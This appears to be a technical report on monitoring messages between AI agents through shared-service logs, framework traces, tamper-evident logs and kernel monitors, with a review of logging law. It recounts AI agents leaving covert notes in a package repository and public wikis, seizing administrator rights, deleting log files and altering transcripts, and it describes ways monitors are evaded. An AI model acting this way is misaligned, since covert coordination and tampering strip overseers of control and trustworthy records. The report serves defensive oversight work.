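| 10:02 | Agent A | Creates a directory named "need-test-file" |
| 10:05 | Agent B | Lists the directories and receives that name |
| 10:09 | Agent B | Uploads "test-file.zip" |
| 10:12 | Agent A | Downloads "test-file.zip" |
| 10:20 | Agent C | Downloads a maths library from the build team |
| 10:31 | Agent D | Downloads "test-file.zip" |

The log produces four arrows: A to B at 10:05, B to A at 10:12, the build team to C at 10:20, and B to D at 10:31. The arrow to C is normal, but the other three connect one agent to another, which should never happen in this repository. An alert on such arrows would go off at 10:05, before B had uploaded anything.

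The graph also shows indirect contact. Agent D never looked at A's note, but information from A could have reached D through B, because B saw the note at 10:05 and uploaded the file at 10:09. If B had uploaded the file at 10:01, before A wrote the note, the file could not have contained anything B learned from the note.

The graph loses arrows when the log is missing details. If the service does not record listings, the arrow from A to B disappears and B's upload seems to have no cause. If all four agents share a credential, the log shows a single user writing entries and reading them back, so every arrow between agents disappears. An investigator would then have to separate the agents by other means, such as their network addresses.

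An arrow means only that information could have passed. D may have downloaded the file and ignored it. To find out whether information did pass in the OpenAI incident, METR used the agents' transcripts, which contain their actions and reasoning. It matched messages that some agents wrote with messages that others read, and counted a read only if the reader responded to the message in some meaningful way. In a separate check of 100 randomly chosen messages, METR's AI analysts traced 93 to the exact action that created them.

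Tracing messages this way showed how far one agent's influence extended. METR identified an agent that handed out hundreds of assignments, which others then divided and passed on. Of 30 randomly selected agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. An operator with a live graph could look for agents with unusually many outgoing arrows and examine or stop those first. Stopping one coordinator might not end the activity, because other large coordinators became more active as the attack on Hugging Face grew.

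On a crowded board, the graph can become too dense to be useful. If 53 agents each post a message and then list the whole board, the graph has 2,756 arrows, one for every ordered pair of agents. These arrows show that every agent could have read every other agent's message, but they give little evidence of who was working with whom. The operator can give less weight to an arrow when the listing returned thousands of names, and more when an agent opened one particular entry. METR found that agents moved towards personal mailboxes, partly because the main listing had become so long. Traffic to a mailbox with one regular reader makes it much clearer who was communicating with whom.

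Caching creates false arrows. When agent A is the first to request a package, the repository fetches it and stores a copy. If agent B later downloads that copy, the rule draws an arrow from A to B, even though A wrote none of the contents. The operator can discard the arrow if the copy matches the public registry's version. The operator should look more closely at requests for items that don't exist in the registry, because the agent may have chosen the name to send a message.

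Entries can also outlast the agents that wrote them. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found files that earlier agents had left in the cache, and used them to regain administrator access. The operator therefore has to keep the record of who wrote an entry for at least as long as it keeps the entry.

Besides drawing the graph, a monitor can check whether an entry belongs in the service. A package repository stores files in a few known formats, mostly under the names of published software, so a directory whose name is a long question in capital letters does not fit. The monitor can also check behaviour, since an agent that is installing a library has no need to create hundreds of directories or list the entire cache. Such rules are easy to write for a package repository because its purpose is narrow, but much harder for a shared notebook or a general database, where almost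 any text could be legitimate. The graph is more useful there because the operator can compare its arrows with a list of agents that have permission to work together, even when the monitor cannot read the entries. METR decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files it identified on OpenAI's board, and most of the files were compressed archives.

A monitor inside the service is reliable only if the service has not been compromised. Agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory on June 26 and again on July 13, and an administrator may be able to change or delete the logs. The service should therefore send each log line immediately to a separate machine, using an account that can add lines but not alter them. A gateway in front of the service can keep a second record of every request, but it would not capture what an agent does by running commands on the server itself.

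For agents on separate hosts, then, the most useful monitor is one at the shared service or directly in front of it, though it covers only that service. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through Artifactory during the incident, but some agents also exchanged files through outside websites, including Hugging Face.

### A public wiki and a British test

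In September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had used another message board, this one on the public internet. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) credits the discovery to Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. The agents were working on a web research task. According to the researchers, they were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it (quoted in *Import AI 472*, Clark, 2026). They found a way to post on an obscure German wiki, where they asked one another for answers.

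Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages over six weeks, posted under 3,700 names the agents chose themselves. Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits and says about half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and an agent responded by directing the others to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors apparently linked to OpenAI came to the site.

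Anyone could read the messages on the wiki, but outsiders could not tell which run had produced a message or which agents had read it. A sensor on an agent's host would provide nearly the reverse. OpenAI was better placed to connect the posts to runs. A full graph would need records from both OpenAI and the wiki, and a company cannot count on getting the access logs of a website it does not control.

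Outsiders soon found more sites. On September 9, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that agents apparently built by OpenAI had used at least a dozen others. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most finds consist of a few posts, and the volunteers have not been able to link most of the sites to any company. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

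METR cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, as evidence that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. AISI's *Incident Report* concerns a security test in which agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which dates the activity to July 25 to 28 and describes 122 attempts at two challenges. Agents took action against real people or organisations in 10 of those attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The institute recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none succeeded.

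AISI discovered the problem on July 28, when it detected "unusual data transfers" leaving its systems. Perimeter monitoring can catch such transfers, but the notes in OpenAI's repository stayed inside the company's network. The first had been there for more than six weeks when a port sweep led responders to the board.

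## Logs written by the agent framework

The simplest logs an operator can collect from an agent framework are transcripts like those METR used to trace messages in OpenAI's repository. The framework can identify which agent is acting and what task it has. Many frameworks can also link the records of several agents, so an investigator can follow a request from one agent to the next.

### How a framework records a message

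The usual method is tracing, which engineers developed for ordinary software made up of many cooperating programs. A trace links the timed steps of one task, called spans, across those programs. Suppose again that agent A needs the missing test file and agent B runs as a separate process on the same host.

Just before A's framework sends the request, it opens a span. It gives the span an identifier and records the start time, the trace the span belongs to and the parent span, the larger step that includes this one. It also stores the receiver's name and, if the operator has enabled it, the message text.

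The framework then attaches the trace ID and the new span's ID to the message. The IDs go in a header in a web request, and in a metadata field inside the message in MCP's local mode.

When the message arrives, B's framework reads the two identifiers. It opens a span in the same trace and records A's span as the parent, so B's work on the request appears under A's request. Once B has answered, both frameworks close their spans with an end time and send them to a collector, a program that gathers spans from many sources and stores them.

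Frameworks need to use the same names for these fields if one tool is to read all their logs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides such names for generative AI. It defines a span called "invoke_agent" for a call to an agent. The span must include the operation and the model's provider, and should include the agent's name, the agent's ID and the conversation's ID when these are available. The address field can hold a local socket path as well as a network address, so the format also works for messages that stay on one machine.

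The conventions have fields for the agent that receives a call, but none for the agent that makes it, so an investigator needs the link to the parent span to identify the caller. Frameworks that follow the conventions also leave out the text of messages unless the operator asks for it. A default trace would show that A called B and waited five seconds, but not what A asked B to do. Operators may choose not to record the text because prompts can contain private data and take up a lot of storage.

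Many tracing systems also save money by keeping only a sample of traces, and OpenTelemetry lists the fields that a framework should fill in early because they can help determine which traces are kept. Sampling does little harm in debugging, where a common fault will recur, but it is poorly suited to oversight because the system may discard the one exchange that matters.

The field names are not yet settled. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where their status is "Development", and that the repository had no official release as of August 21. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. One renamed the field for the model's provider, and another split the "invoke_agent" span into two types, one for calls to agents elsewhere and one for agents in the same process.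 An alert that searches for an old name can stop working without producing an error. Under the conventions, software built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old format until the operator chooses the new one, so two agents on one host may describe the same event in different terms.

### A trace of two agents on one host

The table shows what the two frameworks might record for the missing file. It leaves out the calls to the model, which have their own spans. Times are in seconds from the start of the task.

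| Span | Parent | Written by | Name | Start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A's framework | invoke_agent agent-A | 0.0 to 14.2 |
| 2 | 1 | A's framework | execute_tool run_tests | 2.1 to 5.0 |
| 3 | 1 | A's framework | invoke_agent agent-B | 7.3 to 12.6 |
| 4 | 3 | B's framework | invoke_agent agent-B | 7.4 to 12.5 |
| 5 | 4 | B's framework | execute_tool read_file | 9.8 to 9.9 |

A ran the tests, which failed because the test file was missing. A then asked B for the file, and B read it from disk and returned it. If the operator stores message text, span 3 also contains "the test file is missing, send it".

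An agent is instrumented if its framework contains code that writes spans. If B is not instrumented, the trace lacks spans 4 and 5. It still shows that A called something named "agent-B" and received an answer 5.3 seconds later, but not which file B opened or whether B asked a third agent for help.

If A is not instrumented, spans 1, 2 and 3 are missing, and so are the identifiers that A's framework would have attached to the message. B's framework then starts a new trace in which span 4 has no parent. The request may still appear as B's input, but the record no longer shows who sent it. An uninstrumented sender therefore makes it harder to establish which agents influenced which others than an uninstrumented receiver does.

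The link can also break when both agents are instrumented, if a program between them drops the identifiers. All five spans still exist, but they belong to two separate traces. An investigator would have to join the traces by comparing times and text, which is manageable for two agents but very hard for a thousand.

### Tracing each agent or recording a message bus

An operator can send all messages through a message bus, a program that delivers messages from senders to recipients, instead of relying on each framework to log its own messages. A recorded bus also keeps a copy of each message. When A sends its request, the bus checks A's credential, gives the message the next number in sequence (say, 4102), saves it and delivers it to B.

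The main advantage of the bus is that its record doesn't depend on instrumentation in A or B. If the bus saves each message before delivering it, no message can reach B through the bus without leaving an entry. The bus identifies the sender by checking a credential, whereas in a trace the framework usually fills in the sender's name. The sequence numbers put all messages in a single order, and a jump from 4102 to 4104 shows that an entry is missing.

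A bus records much less about the agents' work. It would store A's request and B's reply, but not the failed test that led A to ask or the file that B opened. It also slows down agents that could otherwise exchange text within one process, and if it fails, all communication between them stops. Like a gateway, it can't tell apart agents that share a credential.

The two records are easy to link if the framework puts the trace's identifier in every message it sends through the bus. An investigator can then start from message 4102 and find the step in A's task that produced it. A message with no identifier, or with one that matches no trace, probably came from an agent that is not instrumented or has bypassed its framework.

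A bus may not leave a lasting record, because the software may delete the messages afterwards, as Claude Code does with its teams' mailboxes. Agents can also communicate through other paths unless the operator closes them.

### Why the framework's log is both useful and easy to undermine

The framework's logs record the sender, receiver and purpose of messages on sanctioned channels more directly than any other observation point. The framework has access to the user's task, each agent's name, the message and the steps before and after it. A gateway can log a request and the credential used to make it, but not the failed test that prompted it. Kernel monitoring shows bytes passing between processes without the task behind them.

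The weakness of this log is that the agent may be able to influence the software that writes it, because the two run close together. The agent always influences part of the content, because the framework records whatever text the agent produces. If the agent's commands run with the same permissions as the framework, the agent may also be able to stop the framework, change its settings or edit its files. An operator can reduce this risk by running the framework outside the sandbox, under an account that the agent's commands cannot use.

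Spans in the same format are more trustworthy when a separate program writes them. In the CNCF demonstration, a collector could save the proxy's spans to an audit log or pass them to security tools. An agent could not keep a request out of that record by altering its own framework. But the proxy's spans describe only network requests, so they would not replace any of the five spans in the table.

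The other weakness is that frameworks recognise only the channels they were built to handle. The framework checks that Toyoda and colleagues tested, for example, covered only tool calls. A message can also pass through a tool call without looking like a message. OpenAI's agents left notes in the package repository by running commands, which appear in the transcripts. A tracing tool would have logged each command as an ordinary tool call with no recipient. When another agent read a note, its tool call would have appeared in a different trace, because the note carried no trace identifier.

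The framework's log may therefore contain both halves of an unsanctioned exchange without linking them, and METR had to match them by content. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free credits in six days. The agents still made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart.

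### Making a log hard to alter

An operator who wants to rely on a log has to keep it out of reach of the agents it describes. Some agents in the OpenAI incident tried to delete log files inside their own containers. METR notes that these files were not the authoritative record, and that other agents had realised this. An operator can protect the framework's log in the same way as a shared service's log, by immediately copying each entry to another machine through an account that can only add entries.

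The delay before copying matters because the agent may be able to reach anything still on the host. Tracing software usually sends a span only after the step has ended, and often holds finished spans for a few seconds to send them in batches. If the framework crashes or someone stops it, any unsent spans are lost. For a step that lasts hours, the framework should therefore send a separate entry when the step begins.

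Append-only storage allows new entries but prevents changes to old ones. Its protection depends on who can turn that rule off. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own monitoring sensors during the incident, so the administrator's credentials for a log store should not be stored anywhere agents might reach. The store should also timestamp each entry itself, because an agent that can write to the log could still submit false entries or hide real ones among thousands of others.

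A hash chain makes changes detectable even when the storage itself fails to prevent them. A hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint. With a cryptographic function such as SHA-256, even a small change to the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. The log stores a fingerprint with each entry, calculated as

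h(i) = H(h(i-1), m(i))

where m(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its fingerprint and h(i-1) is the fingerprint of the entry before it. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry as well as its own.

Suppose a log has three entries, and someone changes the second from "here is test-file.zip" to "I do not have the file". The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters.

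| Entry | Original message | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B: "the test file is missing, send it" | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | B to A: "here is test-file.zip" | 40b9 | e35a |
| 3 | A to B: "received, the tests pass" | d812 | 06f7 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets e35a for the second entry, finds 40b9 in the log and knows that something has changed. If the forger replaces 40b9 with e35a, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because that entry's fingerprint, d812, was calculated from 40b9. Replacing d812 with 06f7 removes that mismatch too. The formula is public and uses no secret key, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can produce a new chain with no mismatches.

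The operator prevents this by keeping an anchor, a copy of a recent fingerprint and its entry number stored where the forger cannot reach it. If another machine holds the note "entry 3, d812", the rewritten log fails the comparison because it ends in 06f7.

Detecting truncation, the removal of entries from the end of the log, also requires an anchor. If someone deletes the third entry, the first two still form a correct chain that ends in 40b9. Nothing in those two entries shows that a third existed, but the outside note does.

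Entries written since the last anchor remain unprotected. OpenAI's main board received between six and seven messages a minute in its first three hours. Anchoring every minute would have left about that many messages unprotected at any moment, while anchoring daily would have left thousands.

None of these measures proves that an entry was true when the framework wrote it. If the framework attaches the wrong sender to a message, or an agent reports a test that it never ran, the chain will preserve the false entry just as it would a true one. To catch such errors, an investigator needs a second record from another source, such as the shared service's log or kernel events.

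### How complete the records of the OpenAI incident were

METR and Redwood Research worked from the agents' transcripts and from about 1.2 million message entries in the repository's cache, which OpenAI copied on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran the repository, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied them. The investigators found attempts to do this but none that succeeded, and they considered it unlikely that the copy had changed in any important way. They could have checked this if the repository's log had used an anchored hash chain.

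The transcripts took longer to assemble. OpenAI first supplied about 80, then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. This selection leaned towards the most obvious attackers. OpenAI later compared it with a large random sample of messages and estimated that it contained roughly 30% of agent activity. The company then searched for every agent whose transcript mentioned the main board's location and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

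METR estimated that the agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it. Most transcripts had small gaps. Some ended early, and others lost a stretch of work when a container reset and returned the agent to an earlier state. Two of the 100 sampled messages that METR tried to trace came from an agent that had lost the relevant period this way. The agent later came across the messages and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. Those messages were still on the board but missing from the agent's transcript, which is a good reason to log both the board and the transcripts.

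The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the action times within the time and computing power available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw the current time, for example by asking its computer for the date. In about 139,000 tests against known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. The tests were concentrated in stretches where known times were close together.

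Timing errors of a few minutes matter when determining which agent influenced another, because they can reverse the order of a note and its apparent answer. A tracing framework would have recorded when every action started and ended, so this gap came from how the transcripts were stored, not from a limit of the framework's logging.

Agents had also altered some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the alterations that METR found were small, obvious tests.

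### What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act contains the most specific legal duties to keep logs, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI used in areas such as hiring or border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and allow the provider and the user to monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

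Article 19 of the Act, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially data protection law, can require a different period for either group. If two companies' agents work together, each company may control only its own part of the record, and neither article requires them to combine the parts.

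These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for those covered by product law. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

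None of the three articles mentions messages between agents. If several agents together form one high-risk system, a provider could reasonably conclude that their messages are events relevant to identifying risks, and log them. A provider could also log only the system's inputs and final decisions and argue that this is enough. The Act probably would not have applied to the OpenAI incident, because it largely exempts testing done before a product is on the market.

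A technical standard may settle some of these details. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes a final draft with common requirements for logging events in AI systems and a model for the information to record. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* links the European version to the AI Act and lists its publication date as June 14, 2027, less than six months before the first logging duties apply.

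In the United States, NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated in October 2026, lists multi-agent systems as one of five proposed subjects. "Super Intelligence" in the title is the term that an executive order now requires federal agencies to use for AI. NIST has released an outline only for predictive AI, so the project has no guidance yet on logging messages between agents, and no date from which such guidance would apply. The existing catalogue has controls for protecting audit records, including storage on separate systems, write-once media and cryptographic protection, which would also suit an agent framework's log.

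OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, lists insecure communication between agents among the ten main risks for agentic applications in a document published in December 2025. It recommends measures including authenticating agents and signing their messages, but following the guidance is voluntary.

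## Monitoring from the host's operating system

On a single host, the kernel can provide a second record for checking a framework's log, because a process must go through the kernel to open a file, start a program or use a socket. This record also covers activity the framework may never log, such as what a script does after an agent starts it from a shell.

### System calls, audit records and eBPF

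Each system call, or request to the kernel, has a name and arguments. To read a file, a Linux process typically calls `openat` with the file's path, receives a number that stands for the open file, and then calls `read` with that number. It uses `execve` to run a program and `connect` to open a connection. A monitor can record the time, the process, the arguments and the result of each call.

Linux has a built-in audit system. An administrator writes rules that specify which system calls or files to record, and the kernel passes a record of each match to a background program, which saves it. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent-Warden* that earlier research traced much of the overhead of such logging to moving records out of the kernel. Busy systems can also lose events.

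Most newer monitors use eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs in the kernel. It dates from 2014 and later spread to macOS and Windows, according to *ProfInfer* (2026). An engineer attaches a program to a hook, such as the start or end of a system call, and the kernel runs the program whenever it reaches that point. Before loading the program, the kernel checks that it will finish and use memory safely. The program can keep tables in the kernel, so it can discard irrelevant events there and send on the rest.

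Whether a monitor can block an event depends on which hook it uses. At the end of a call, the monitor can tell whether the call succeeded, so it doesn't mistake a failed read for a delivered message, but it is too late to stop the read. To block the read, the monitor has to run earlier, at the points where the kernel decides whether to allow an operation. ActPlane, which supplied the kernel checks in the test by Toyoda and colleagues, can run at either point. According to *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a rule can deny an operation in advance, kill the process afterwards or only notify the agent. Killing a process does not remove a message it has already written.

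If a blocking monitor registers an agent's process too late, the agent can act before any rule applies. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by holding the new process until its rules are in place. Activating a rule before listing the processes it covers would briefly apply it to every process on the host, so *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) fills in the list first.

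### AgentSight: matching a model's text to events on the machine

A list of system calls reveals little about why an agent made them. Researchers call the distance between low-level events and their meaning the semantic gap. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents, notes that a kernel monitor records `connect()` or `write()`, not "send email" or "query database". In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent writing a data analysis script produces the same kind of events as a hijacked agent writing a malicious program. Messages between agents have the same problem, since a few bytes in a file could be a request for help or an ordinary setting.

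AgentSight, published in August 2025, tries to close the gap by collecting both the text and the events. It first captures the agent's exchanges with its model. Encryption hides these on the network, but the framework passes readable text to an encryption library before sending it and gets readable text back when a reply arrives. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the library's functions and copies the text there. The operator doesn't have to change the framework or route its traffic through a proxy.

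AgentSight records kernel events from the agent's process and every process descended from it. A filter in the kernel discards events from all other processes. The recorded events include opening files, starting programs and making connections.

Finally, it correlates the two records using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the activity falls in a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's response, and whether the same text, such as a filename, appears in both the response and a system call. A second language model then reads the combined record and explains anything suspicious.

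Zheng and colleagues reported three case studies. In the hijacking test, a coding agent had been asked to build a program, but a hidden instruction on a web page led it to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37 before the second model flagged them. In another case, a research agent kept running a web search with the same incorrect arguments, and the second model identified the loop.

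The third case was the team of six Claude Code subagents that lost time over locked files. Even after merging, its record contained 3,153 events. The researchers suggested that a clearer division of roles could save time and money. The case shows that kernel events can reveal when agents delay one another, but the researchers did not report following a particular message from one subagent to another. The case studies give examples of what AgentSight can find, but the researchers did not report how often it misses problems or raises false alarms.

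The paper reports an average overhead of under 3% across three tasks, each run three times with and without AgentSight. The slowdown was 3.4% for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later tested AgentSight with a newer version of Claude Code and measured slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on similar tasks, for the same average of 2.9%.

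AgentSight monitors agents at two boundaries, the kernel and the encryption library. The claim that an agent has to cross both is truer of the kernel, because the encryption library runs inside the framework's own process. Bao and colleagues note that frameworks use different libraries, and that the operator has to attach the monitor to the correct function for each one. If the operator chooses the wrong function, the monitor still receives kernel events but not the text.

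### Following a file from one agent to another

AgentSight's clues work best when an action closely follows a model's response, and poorly when agent B reads a file that agent A left several minutes earlier, because B's process does not descend from A's and the time window has closed. Agent-Warden, published in September 2026, solves this by attaching a mark to the file.

The operator first marks the agent's main process, and any process it starts inherits the mark. When a marked process successfully writes to a file, Agent-Warden marks the file, and any unmarked process that later reads the file receives the mark. When a child process ends, its mark passes to its parent. This rule can create false links, because the parent may never have used the child's output, but it keeps short-lived helper programs connected to the agent that started them.

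Agent-Warden attaches the mark to the kernel's internal record of the file, so renaming the file does not remove the mark. Each event also goes to a program outside the kernel, which builds a graph of processes and files.

To test this, Cui and colleagues had an agent's script write a file and rename it. A separate program, which the agent had not started, then read the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each of its two versions on two types of processor. Langfuse, a tool that collects traces from instrumented applications, recorded the agent's own steps but did not link them to the separate program. Agent-Warden slowed a synthetic workload by 0.2% to 3.5%. The researchers designed the chain themselves, so the result shows that the rules work as intended but does not show how many false links they would create on a busy machine.

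Suppose agent A now leaves the note "the test file is missing, send it" in a file, and agent B finds it seven minutes later. A monitor that combined AgentSight's text capture with Agent-Warden's file tracking could record the following events. The process numbers are invented.

| Time | Process | Event | Source of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11.20 | 410, A's framework | Receives a tool call containing the note | Encryption library |
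| 10:02:11.24 | 410, A's framework | Starts a shell, process 415 | Kernel |
| 10:02:11.26 | 415, A's shell | Writes 33 bytes to "request.txt" | Kernel |
| 10:09:30.08 | 520, B's framework | Starts a shell, process 530 | Kernel |
| 10:09:30.10 | 530, B's shell | Reads 33 bytes from "request.txt" | Kernel |
| 10:09:30.40 | 520, B's framework | Sends its model a prompt containing the note | Encryption library |

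The four kernel events show that A's process (415) wrote to the file before B's process (530) read it, so information could have passed from A to B. The equal byte counts suggest that B read the whole note, but they don't show what it contained.

To recover the content, the monitor also has to capture the text in the first and last rows, or copy the data as A writes it. Opening the file the next day may be too late, because another process may have changed or deleted it. Copying every write would preserve the note, but it would also fill the log with program output and private data.

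Agent-Warden's mark would not be enough to identify the sender. In its published model, the mark is a single yes-or-no value, and both agents already have it if the operator monitors both. An investigator would have to identify the sender from the separate write and read events.

Later tools use more specific labels. ContractWarden can distinguish up to 64 tasks. AgentLoupe, from October 2026, gives each independent prompt its own number and attaches that number to the processes, files and sockets that the agent then uses. An investigator can trace a file that B read to the model exchange that led A to write it.

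Bao and colleagues tested this with two separate sessions. The first wrote an instruction into a project file, and the second followed that instruction while handling an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the sessions through the file. It slowed the three test tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Its developers have not yet measured how often it misses links or creates false ones.

False links are a serious problem because labels spread. If every process that reads a labelled file passes the label to everything it writes, most of the machine may soon appear connected to the first agent. AgentLoupe limits this spread by starting a new label with each prompt and keeping only a reference to the old one.

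### Tether: rules that depend on earlier events

Once labels persist, a monitor can apply rules that depend on what happened earlier. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities published *Tether* in November 2026. The system it presents, also called Tether, does a trial run of each command before letting it affect the machine.

Tether runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system, so any changes stay separate from the real files. It traces the command's system calls and holds outgoing network requests at a local proxy. It then translates the calls into 11 kinds of action, such as "copy" and "upload", and compares these actions with a policy. If the policy allows them, Tether applies the file changes and releases the requests; otherwise, it discards both.

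In the researchers' main example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies a sensitive inventory over the report, so Tether marks the report as sensitive. When the agent runs the same upload command again, Tether blocks it. A monitor that checked each command separately would have to allow both uploads or block both.

The researchers wrote the policy in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved seven properties of it, including that secret data stays on local machines. These proofs depend on a correct translation from system calls to actions, so they tested the translation with randomly generated workflows and had an AI agent try to get past the monitor. Up to 40% of the agent's attempts succeeded against early versions, and none succeeded after two rounds of fixes.

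On two sets of recorded coding tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and stopped 4.7% of harmless runs. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a language model to review commands, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of harmless runs. Giving auto mode Tether's policy reduced its false alarms to 3.5% of harmless runs, but it also caught slightly fewer attacks.

The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs in which Tether could trace every action. It excludes runs that used databases or background processes, although a stricter policy could block many of them. In each set, more than a fifth of the runs would have required a judgement about content, such as whether an agent had made a harmful change to a file it was allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues leave extending Tether to teams of agents to future work.

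### What has changed since 2025

AgentSight infers links after the events and only records them. The 2026 tools attach labels as events happen, and three of them can also block.

| System | Published | How it links events | Can it block? | Slowdown in its developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | August 2025 | Ancestry, timing and matching text | No | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| ActPlane | June 2026 | Labels on processes, files and network addresses | Yes | 1.9% to 8.4% |
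| Agent-Warden | September 2026 | Marks on processes and files | No | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| ContractWarden | September 2026 | Labels on processes, files, pipes and local sockets | Yes | 12% to 62% |
| AgentLoupe | October 2026 | A label for each prompt, on processes, files and sockets | No | 4.5% to 8% |
| Tether | November 2026 | Labels on files and network addresses | Yes | Substantial; it uses `strace`, a slow tracing tool, instead of eBPF |

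These figures do not rank the tools, because the workloads differ. ContractWarden's tests did almost nothing except open, read and close files, so there was little other work to mask the monitor's overhead. On the same tests, ActPlane slowed the machine by 33% to 179%, far more than in its own developers' tests. Real agents spend much of their time waiting for a model. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) measured ten agent frameworks and found that waiting took about 47% to 78% of the running time. For most agents, the slowdown is therefore likely to be closer to the lower figures.

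Blocking tools may not stop messages between agents. In one ContractWarden test, process A read a protected file and then wrote to another file, which process B read. ContractWarden let the information through but cut off B's access to the network. It did the same when A used a pipe or a local socket, and it passed all 570 runs of its 19 tests. Cutting off B's network access keeps data from leaving the machine, but the two processes could still coordinate.

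ActPlane is better suited to separating agents. Its rules can prevent a subagent from writing outside its assigned directory, and different agents on one host can have different rules. A subagent inherits its parent's rules and can add to them but not weaken them.

Someone still has to turn the operator's intentions into such rules. Zheng and colleagues studied 1,361 instructions that software projects had written for their agents, and found that a kernel monitor like ActPlane could enforce about 45% of them. Most of the others concerned the contents of files or the agent's reasoning and style. Even enforceable instructions often need more context. For example, a monitor can't enforce "run the tests before committing" until someone specifies which command runs the tests. ActPlane lets the agent fill in these details, but only rules loaded before the agent starts have its full safety guarantee.

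### Which messages the kernel misses

A function call between two agents in one process produces no kernel event, so no monitor in the table would record it. With shared memory, a monitor can record which processes have access to the region, but not how many messages they exchange. Agent-Warden has the same limitation with files that a process maps into its memory. Tether blocks shared memory altogether, which is safer but would break programs that need it.

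Pipes and local sockets produce events, but a monitoring tool has to be designed to follow them. ContractWarden and AgentLoupe follow local sockets, while Agent-Warden does not yet cover them.

Agents that share a process share one identity in the kernel. Agent-Warden and ContractWarden keep one label for the whole process, including all its threads (sequences of instructions that can run in parallel). AgentLoupe starts its labels from the thread that sent the prompt, which could separate agents on different threads but probably not agents that take turns on the same one. An operator who wants to tell reliably which agent did what should therefore run each agent in its own process.

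A monitor can also miss an agent's helper programs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that an eBPF monitor may cover only one process. The paper's own monitor had to be extended to cover child processes and commands that start containers.

Finding agents that the operator did not start is harder, because they look like developers' ordinary tools. Canale and Soulis, who worked on Windows machines, point out that installing a package with `npm`, like running an agent, downloads data over an encrypted connection and runs shell commands. An agent's main process may be Python or a code editor, which have many other legitimate uses. This matters less for agents the operator launches, since the operator can label their processes from the start.

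The volume of events varies widely between agent frameworks. On the same 11 coding tasks, Hong found that MetaGPT started 117.2 programs per tool call, while CAMEL started 3.0. A monitor that keeps up with one framework may therefore lose records under another. ContractWarden counts lost records and blocks actions independently of its log, so a full log does not let a forbidden action through.

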